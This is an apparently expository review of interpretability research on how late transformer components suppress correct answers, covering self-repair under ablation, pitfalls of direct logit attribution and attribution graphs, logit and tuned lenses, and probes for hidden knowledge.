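Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that the final layer lowers the probability of correct facts. They gave GPT-2 Small 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct capital, which rose in the later layers and then fell sharply at the end. They saw similar declines in other models and tasks.

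The copy suppression heads 10.7 and 11.10 do not explain this decline, because they mainly lowered the prediction of the country's name, which occurs in the prompt, and had little effect on the capital. Lv and colleagues attribute the decline to two other parts of the model. One is the attention heads in the last layer. Most of them attend to the first token, and some copy frequent tokens such as "and" and "a" from there. When the researchers made the heads attend only to the current position, the capital's probability at that point in the layer rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

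The other part is the last MLP. Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a fixed vector, and compared this vector with the direction from the right answer to an "average" token, weighted by word frequency. The cosine similarity was 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium (1 means the same direction), 0.661 in GPT-2 Large, and relatively small in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the vector in GPT-2 Small nevertheless raised the capital's probability to 25.93%, from a starting value given as 5.53% in the main text and 15.51% in the appendix. Lv and colleagues call their hypothesis about the MLP "anecdotal" because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

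They interpret the decline as protection against overconfidence, but part of it probably reflects uncertainty about what kind of word comes next, rather than about the capital. "The capital of France is" can reasonably continue with words other than "Paris". GPT-2 Small tended to continue it with "not", and the decline was smaller when the prompt included examples showing that a city name should follow.

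The fixed vector is also the same for every country, so subtracting it might raise the names of capitals in general, but it can't pick out Paris for France and Rome for Italy. To establish that the final layer hides knowledge of a particular capital, researchers would need to show that removing the layer's effect raises "Paris" more than "Rome" when the question is about France.

### How much calibration explains

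Calibration explains entropy neurons well, and it fits the finding that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence. Lad and colleagues also found that entropy, measured with the logit lens, sometimes rises in the last layers of Pythia models. But suppression neurons can make the model more confident in its top choice by lowering the scores of unlikely words. Lad and colleagues think suppression neurons both raise and lower confidence.

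Late layers can also make a model too confident. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen and Llama models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, raised the ratings of wrong answers. Adjusting the outputs of these components reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. A written rating is different from the probability of a token, so this result does not contradict the research on entropy neurons.

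Even a neuron that formed because it improves calibration can hurt performance on a particular test if its usual correction is wrong for most of the questions. We can't tell from the weights which questions those are. A neuron that lowers predictions for all years by a similar amount might cause some other word to replace a year as the top answer, but this would not show that the model knew which year was right. Nor can we tell from a count of neurons how often each one is active. Lad and colleagues measured effects over many tokens, and acknowledge that this may average out effects on particular kinds of token.

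As with the capitals, the test would be to switch the neuron off and see whether the right answer gains more than similar wrong ones. Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later components may also respond to the change.

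## How suppression distorts ablation and attribution

When researchers ablate a component, later components read a changed residual stream and may add something different to it. The measured effect can then differ from what the component contributed. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and a later negative head subtracts 1, leaving 2. Without the copying head, the negative head has little to suppress and subtracts only 0.1, so the difference is −0.1. The measured loss is therefore 2.1, although the copying head contributed 3.

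Researchers call this self-repair, because later components make up for part of the damage within the same forward pass. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. Applied to the logit difference here, that gives −2.1 − (−3) = 0.9. Other kinds of later component would produce different losses:

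| Later component | Its contribution before ablation | Its contribution after | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that responds | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Negative head | −1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Backup head | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Component that erases the copying head's output | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution would credit the copying head with 3 in every row. An ablation result near zero could mean either that a later component erases everything the head writes, or that the head matters a great deal but a backup can fully replace it.

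### The Hydra effect and other sources of self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and applied direct logit attribution to every later layer before and after each replacement. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to raise the top token's logit more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

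In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs did more of the repair when the ablated layer was later in the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for the repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the reason GPT-2 has backup heads.

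Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose. A small number of erasure neurons caused some of the self-repair. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron that depends on that component subtracts 0.7x, ablating the component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer compensated for 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons respond on different prompts, which makes them hard to catalogue.

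The final normalisation step can also cause self-repair, even if no later head or neuron changes. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 1 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.3 − 1.02 = −0.72, which understates the head's contribution by more than a quarter. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider this figure rough.

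### Negative heads and backup heads

In the IOI task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured after removing the name movers. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its score. Backup heads also contribute to the self-repair by attending more to "Mary" and copying it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads compensate for ablated name movers in GPT-2 Small. Removing three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held these backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the heads' response helped preserve the behaviour.

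Self-repair does not by itself show that the intact model was suppressing an answer, because a backup head can repair the damage without ever having lowered the answer's score. To distinguish suppression from backup, researchers need to know whether the component that made the repair was lowering the score before the ablation.

### Does the model react to damage?

Words like "repair" and "backup" suggest that components switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they simply keep responding to their input as they always do. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each, one or two "core" neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the core's signal in steps and measured how much later components supported the right verdict. Within the normal range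 of activations, the response was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when it carries no information about the verdict, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If we treat removing the copying head as λ = 0, the negative head in the opening example would have own = −0.1 and γ = −0.9. At λ = 0.5, it would subtract 0.55.

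Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well, with no sign of a threshold at which components switch on. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change in a Pythia model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell towards zero.

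However, a counterweight need not be a suppressor. A backup head whose contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 also has a negative slope, even though it supports the right answer throughout. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI task followed the law, and that all seven were counterweights. This shows how the heads respond to the name movers, but it does not show that all seven normally work against the answer. The evidence from larger models is limited to one true-or-false task and to components that the researchers picked for their effect on words such as "true" and "false".

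The same research shows why the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to zero pushes it three times as far towards "false" as the false statement does, instead of removing the signal. Later components then respond to an exaggerated "false". Replacing the activation with its average is neutral for this pair of statements only if the average is near 3.

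Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalisation scale during the experiment. Researchers can go further and hold all later components at their original outputs. This prevents self-repair, but it also blocks the ablated component's normal effects through those later components, so the experiment measures only its direct contribution.

Self-repair can also conceal the effect of a suppressor. If a head subtracts 1 from the right answer's logit, removing that head should raise the logit by 1. But if a second negative head then subtracts 0.4 more, the logit rises by only 0.6, and the right answer may still not be the top prediction. So if ablating one suppressor doesn't recover an answer, that is weak evidence that the model didn't have the answer.

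### When direct logit attribution credits erased output

Direct logit attribution avoids self-repair because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can credit a component for output that never reaches the logits. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, by Janiak, Rager and colleagues, demonstrates this in a small four-layer model. The output of head 0.2 stayed in the residual stream almost unchanged until layer 2, where six of the eight heads removed about 90.7% of it. To check that these heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers hid its output from the part of their input that determines what they write. With it hidden, 91% of the output remained after layer 2, compared with 12% normally.

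Given a sentence about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom". The output of head 0.2 points partly in the direction of "bottom", and attribution indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its apparent contribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text instead, and also across 300 random texts, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose "bottom". It writes much the same output whatever the text, and later heads erase most of it.

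Someone looking for hidden answers could easily misread such a case as an early head writing "bottom" as a candidate answer and later heads suppressing it. The logit lens might appear to confirm this misreading if it was applied between the writing and the erasure.

Negative contributions are also very common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions to the predicted token's logit in 18 models and found that the negative ones were typically seven times as large as the net total. For example, positive contributions of 8 and negative contributions of 7 would leave a net total of 1. Oskin attributes most of the negative part to housekeeping in the residual stream rather than to a rival answer. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, eight components were enough to reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. This supports Oskin's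 interpretation for the predicted token, but the other components could still have been lowering the score of a different, correct token.

Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers, since a component that always favours "bottom" would then help on some and hurt on others. They also recommend activation patching, but this lets later components respond, so self-repair becomes a problem again. McGrath and colleagues apply attribution before and after an ablation, which helps locate these responses. This method still misses components that act only through other components, and with a fixed normalisation scale it misses most of what entropy neurons do.

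### Circuits without their negative parts

Researchers use circuit discovery to find a small set of components that explains how a model does a task. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for components that help with the task will miss negative heads and so give an unfaithful explanation. In the opening example, a circuit with only the copying head would have a logit difference of 3, while the full model's is 2.

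A circuit that leaves out suppressors appears to do the task better than the full model, and it will score higher if researchers score circuits by how strongly they favour the right answer. Ranking components by the size of their effect, whatever its sign, helps researchers avoid overlooking suppressors. Comparing the circuit's output with the model's, rather than with the right answer, shows when a suppressor is missing. Discarding components with negative effects would remove the ones most likely to hide an answer.

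Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair reduces their measured importance. But borderline components may be wrongly included or left out, and backup heads may have almost no effect until another component is disabled.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A dormant backup and an irrelevant head may both score zero in the intact model, but only the backup becomes important in the second test. In the IOI task, a randomly chosen known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact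 model. They also measured the gap between a circuit's response to losing the name movers and the full model's response. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads did not reduce it.

This method requires researchers to already know the main components. It is also a poor way to find negative heads, because their effect should shrink when the components they suppress are gone. On a wider set of tasks, the ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank agreement of 0.12).

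### Features missing from attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace a model's output back through individual features rather than heads or layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built them in *Circuit Tracing* by training a substitute for the MLPs of two Anthropic models. The substitute has millions of features, most of them inactive at any one time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph for a given prompt contains the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error terms for what the substitute fails to reproduce. Each connection's value is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the connections leading to it.

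An attribution graph can show partial suppression of a feature but not complete suppression, because it includes only active features. Suppose one feature adds 5 to a target feature's input and another subtracts 2. The total is 3, so the target is active and the graph includes the negative connection. If the second feature subtracts 6 instead, the total is −1, so the target is inactive, and the graph omits both the target and the connection that switched it off.

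Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer instead of declining to give one, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph leaves those features out. The researchers found them by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active for at least one prompt in each pair.

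Such comparisons work well when researchers know what to contrast. Researchers can also add an inactive feature to a graph, but they have many to choose from. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, and only about 235 were active per token on average. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search could miss features with more than one suppressor. If a target feature receives an input of 5 and two other features each subtract 6, removing only one of them leaves the target off.

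Looking at the weights for all prompts at once does not solve the problem. There are many meaningless connections between features, and one way to filter them out is to adjust each weight by how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × (average of a₁ × a₂) / (average of a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the earlier and later features. If the earlier feature always switches the later one off, at least one activation is always zero, so the adjusted weight is zero too and the filter removes the most effective suppressors.

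Researchers also have to prune the graphs to make them readable. The pruning method either takes the absolute values of connections, so a suppressor can stay in the graph but counts as if it promoted its target, or sets negative values to zero, which removes the suppressor's influence. The method also weights each output token by its probability, so features that support an answer with a probability of 1% get little weight. Researchers can trace a suppressed answer's token instead of the one the model produced, but only if they already suspect which answer the model is suppressing.

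The graphs also treat each head's attention pattern as fixed and do not explain how it arose. They can include what a copy suppression head subtracts, but not why the head attended to that word. They would miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI task, which is to change where the name movers attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs.

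Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, measured changes in attention directly. In the open model Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin turned down features for rhymes with "out" and turned up a feature for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.457. One head attended less to the position where the features were changed, and others attended more. In the one prompt tested, the shift in the head that attended less was 13 times weaker when Jacopin turned up "around" without turning down the competing rhyme. These results identify heads that responded to the intervention, but a change in attention alone does not prove that a head carried the decision.

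Other recent methods start from something besides the model's output. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, traces the input to one chosen feature. Tracing the input to an inactive feature in the same way could show which other features were suppressing it. But the traced features accounted for only 46% of the input to features in the image part of the network, and error terms for another 30%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds graphs from how features change when researchers inject a concept into a language model, so the graphs can include features that become less active, such as the paper's "gate" features. These graphs trace only the effects of the injected concept, so researchers still need some idea of what to look for.

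## Correct answers that appear in middle layers and fade before the output

Researchers can look for a suppressed answer more easily when they already know what it is. They can ask a model questions, pick out the questions it gets wrong, and follow the right answer's score through the layers. If the score rises in the middle layers and falls at the end, late components may have suppressed the answer. But the score can also fall for other reasons, and most of the best-known cases allow a simpler explanation.

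### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The models had to give the count as the next token, without written reasoning. Across 10,000 prompts, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

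Yet the researchers could read the counts from the models' internal states. For each letter and layer, they trained a linear probe on the state at the last token of the word and tested it on words held out from training. Accuracy was above 80% in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letter counts within a single token were over 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to get lost before it reaches that position.

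The probes' 80% is not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes' data included words without the letter and excluded any letter count with fewer than 1,000 words. For a rare letter such as "q", that may have left only counts of 0 and 1, in which case guessing would score 50%.

To find out what happened to the right count, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each step they measured a gap:

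gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the right count

They treated any growth in this gap as suppression of the correct count. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to the gap on average.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
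| MLP in the last layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The total was much smaller in Llama, though its last MLP had nearly as large an effect as Qwen's. The results varied a lot between prompts. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count, but "negative circuits" in the last layers override it.

### Suppression or a habit of answering "1"?

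The gap grows when the right count loses probability or the wrong answer gains it. The distinction matters because Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to most prompts, whatever the true count. Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the counts, and they also depended little on the word. In an invented example that ignores all other tokens, the right count is 2, and a late component either raises the logit of "1" by 0.69 or lowers the logit of "2" by 0.88.

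| | "1" | "2" (right) | "3" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the component acts | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After it raises "1" | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| After it lowers "2" | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The gap between "1" and the right count, "2", is the same whether the component raises "1" or lowers "2". But "2" is still 1.4 times as likely as "3" when the component raises "1", whereas it becomes less likely than "3" when the component lowers "2", as we would expect if the component suppressed the right count in particular. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing "2" with "3". They can also test prompts where "1" is correct, since a component that favours "1" should help there.

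The choice of prompts also guarantees part of the result. The model's final answer is the most likely token at the output, so on wrongly answered prompts the gap must end above zero. The gap starts close to zero because the lens typically gives no digit much probability in early layers. It therefore has to grow between the early layers and the output, even in a model that picks its answer more or less at random, as Llama seemed to.

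Activation patching provides some evidence that does not depend on this gap. The researchers copied internal states from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different count, then compared the right count's logit with the average of the other two. Copying the output of one late head in Qwen made the result worse by 10–15%. But they used only pairs where the model already favoured the right count on the first prompt. Since Qwen favours "1", the right count was probably "1" in many of these pairs, and a head that lowers the logit for "1" works against the model's default. Such a head may be reducing the model's confidence in an answer it already favours, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 Small, and it would not explain why Qwen answers "1" when the right count is 2.

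A model that always gives the same answer can still carry a lot of information about which answer is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its internal states scored the valid conclusion higher than the invalid one in about 96% of pairs. But the model's own logits did almost as well, with the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit higher for the valid conclusion in about 89% of pairs.

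The difference was positive for every conclusion. If it were typically 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, the model would say "yes" to all of them, and subtracting 5 each time would fix the problem. Villuri and colleagues chose a constant to subtract using arguments with other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by shifting the difference in the same way.

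They suggest comparing the logits with a probe whenever a model's answers are no better than chance:

- If the logits rank the answers well, the model has worked out something useful, but its threshold is in the wrong place.
- If only the probe ranks them well, the information exists inside the model but does not reach the output.
- If neither does, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer.

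They found a small case of the second kind in a task about following directions on a grid. On short routes, the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the logits only 59%. On long routes, both were close to chance.

To test whether letter-counting errors come mainly from a default towards "1", researchers could subtract each digit's average logit over all the prompts. If accuracy then rose sharply, the default would be the main problem, and the counts would have reached the output. Datta and colleagues do not report this test, so their results cannot distinguish a default from suppression of the right count.

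### When late layers copy false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models copy wrong answers from their prompts. They gave 11 models classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt began with up to 40 worked examples, and in some prompts they consistently swapped the labels, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative".

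"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to compare accuracy at each layer when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and when their labels were swapped. Accuracy was about the same in the early layers. After a "critical layer", it kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones. The paper calls this overthinking, because stopping the model early gave better answers. The table shows average accuracy over 14 tasks for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, when different parts of the layers after layer 16 were removed.

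| Parts removed | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| All late layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Late attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Late MLPs | 65.8% | 38.0% |

A constant preference for one label cannot explain this, because in tasks with two labels the researchers counted an answer as right only if the correct label's probability was above its median over the whole dataset. The effect was much smaller in some other models. For example, removing the late layers of GPT-NeoX raised accuracy with swapped labels only from 45.2% to 46.1%.

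Late attention heads caused much of the effect. Some of them attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and copy them. When Halawi and colleagues removed five such heads from GPT-J, the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels shrank by 38.9% on average. In a simple test task, these heads raised the swapped label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. The model may therefore have output the wrong label mainly because that label's logit rose.

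Whether the early answer was the right one is also debatable. Someone who labels 40 positive sentences "negative" may want the model to continue the pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) draws a parallel with off-by-one addition, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 imply that the model should add one to every sum. It reports that models handle both tasks in two steps, with the second building on the result of the first. Given 3 + 3, a model would compute 6 and then change it to 7. The logit lens might show "6" rising and then fading, even though the model used it to reach 7.

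### Facts that appear late or not at all

For factual questions, the logit lens often shows no early answer that later layers could suppress. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and looked for the first layer at which the right answer's first token was among the top ten. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of the right answers did not enter the top ten before the final layer, and none ranked first. Across five models of similar size, the share that stayed out of the top ten ranged from about 27% in Mistral to 93% in Pythia.

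Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network. But these percentages combine answers that appear in the final layer with answers that never appear. The second group may be large, since Qwen chose the right option only 22% of the time in a multiple-choice version of the test. TruthfulQA's answers are also often whole sentences, whose first word may reveal little about the fact. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the share fell to 37.3%. The results count against the idea that right answers usually rank first in the middle layers and then fade, but they don't establish when a model retrieves a fact.

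In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a right or a wrong one-word answer to each of 300 questions and applied the logit lens at the position of that word. After a wrong answer, the late layers of several models gave the wrong word about 11.5 times the probability of the right one.

This apparent strong suppression of the right answer may only be the lens picking up the word that the model has just read, since the models also favoured the right word when Marín had added that one. In a July 2026 revision, Marín accepts that the models might be either rejecting a wrong answer or conforming to it, and proposes adding an unrelated word as a control. Copying states from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, did not reliably restore the right word in the two models where this test worked.

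Marín also trained probes to tell whether the added answer was right. In LLaMA-2 13B, their accuracy peaked at 85% about a third of the way through the network and fell to 76% by the end. The distinction became harder to detect, but this may be only because the model no longer needed to represent it clearly.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a precise definition of hidden knowledge. For a given question, they take a set of right and wrong answers, score each one, and calculate

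K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

An external score is computed only from the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

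The researchers tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, and another language model judged which were right. For the 64% of questions where the samples did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it.

The three external scores were the probability of generating the candidate answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after the model had read the question and the candidate answer.

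One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when ranked by the probability of generating it, in five when ranked by the probability of "True", and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

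The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than measuring the probability of generating it, so a tester can recover some of the missing knowledge by asking the model to judge answers.

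For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where none of the 1,000 answers was right in any wording. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

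A constant default, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer "yes" to everything, can't explain these results, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. The probe also didn't just learn to favour likely answers, even though the right answers in its training data were the model's own top answers and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. If it had, it would have put an answer that the model never produced near the bottom of its ranking.

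But the comparison gave the probe an advantage, since Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled questions and used the external scores without any training. They also tested only three of the many possible external scores. A classifier trained on several output probabilities might close part of the gap between the external scores and the probe.

More importantly, the experiment does not show that anything was suppressed. The probe reads the model's state after the researchers have supplied the answer, so it tests whether the model can recognise the answer, not whether it had retrieved it from the question alone. The researchers themselves compare the result to having a word on the tip of the tongue, when a person cannot recall the word but would recognise it at once. To look for suppression, they would have to find the answer in the model's state before supplying it, and then identify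 components that lower the answer's score.

### Unused information

Information inside a model is unused if the components that produce the answer do not respond to it. It is suppressed if it would raise the correct answer's score but another component blocks or cancels the increase. A probe can detect the information in either case.

Unanswerable questions show a clear gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model does. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe on the layer-15 state distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. If a late component were only weakening a signal to decline, we would still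 expect more refusals on unanswerable questions.

The probe may also have detected the style of the questions rather than their answerability, since the answerable ones came from quiz datasets and many of the unanswerable ones were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. Also, a thoughtful reply to a subjective question is not necessarily a mistake.

Probes can also read a right answer and a wrong one at the same time. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes to read the correct option and another to read the option the model would choose. Both sets worked, though the probes for the model's choice were more accurate, often above 90%. The two sets often disagreed, which could mean either that the model weighs the correct option and rejects it or that it chooses without using that information.

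Researchers need interventions to tell these cases apart. For letter counting, the three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the layers should show | What should happen without the late components |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the count | A probe can read the count, but the logit lens does not favour it over the other counts | The right count gains no advantage over the others |
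| The model defaults to "1" | The right count stays ahead of the other wrong count, while "1" overtakes both | The right count gains on "1" but not on the other wrong count |
| Late components suppress the right count | The right count pulls ahead of all the wrong counts and then loses its lead | The right count gains on all the wrong counts |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model. Self-repair could also hide a gain after an ablation, unless researchers remove the last components in the network.

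### When the logit lens misreads a layer

A word can seem to fade because the logit lens overrated it in the middle layers. In some models, the earlier layers are severely mismatched with the output matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

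They also compared the average probability that the lens and the final output gave each token. In most layers of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens therefore gives some tokens too much probability and others too little across all kinds of text, and these errors disappear only near the output.

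Their alternative, the tuned lens, adjusts the state h at each layer before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which researchers train to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. This corrects much of the error, but the training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model's output does not reflect. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions that most influence the tuned lens also tends to have a large effect on the model's output.

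*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that halfway through a 12-layer model, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. At the output, both reached 39.0%. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some point for about 47% of tokens, so for about 8% the correct token ranked first earlier but not at the output. Some of this must be luck, because 13 readings have more chances to be right than one. Before treating such cases as lost knowledge, researchers should check how often equally plausible wrong tokens also rank first and then fade.

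The tuned lens can miss suppression because researchers train it to match the model's final output, so it can learn to reproduce the effects of late suppression. If the last layers always favour "1" on counting prompts, a tuned lens trained on such prompts may show "1" from the early layers on and miss the right count. Belrose and colleagues still saw overthinking, however, when they applied the tuned lens to the swapped-label tasks. On factual questions, Gao found that the two lenses gave nearly the same share of late or missing answers in Qwen2.5-7B, 85.7% and 85.9%, although they agreed on the exact layer for only 74.9% of them.

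### What a probe can learn by itself

Halawi and colleagues consider the logit lens a stricter test than a probe, because a probe can pick up patterns that the model ignores. The logit lens reads only along directions that the model itself converts into logits.

Researchers often check a probe with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real task may reflect memorisation. Datta and colleagues argue that they did not need this check because they tested their probes on new words. Testing on new words does rule out the possibility that the probes succeeded by memorising each word's count.

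But a probe could still do better than chance by estimating the word's length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. The probe might also do the counting itself. If one part of the state represents a "p" as the second letter and another represents a "p" as the third, a linear probe can add them up even if the model never does. The model would then have the information needed to count the letters without having counted them.

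Comparisons with simpler methods help with the first problem. In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that word overlap with the premises ranked 76% of pairs correctly and a separate text-reading model ranked 64% correctly, compared with 96% for the probe. But when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted whether an answer was right at least as well as the probes did.

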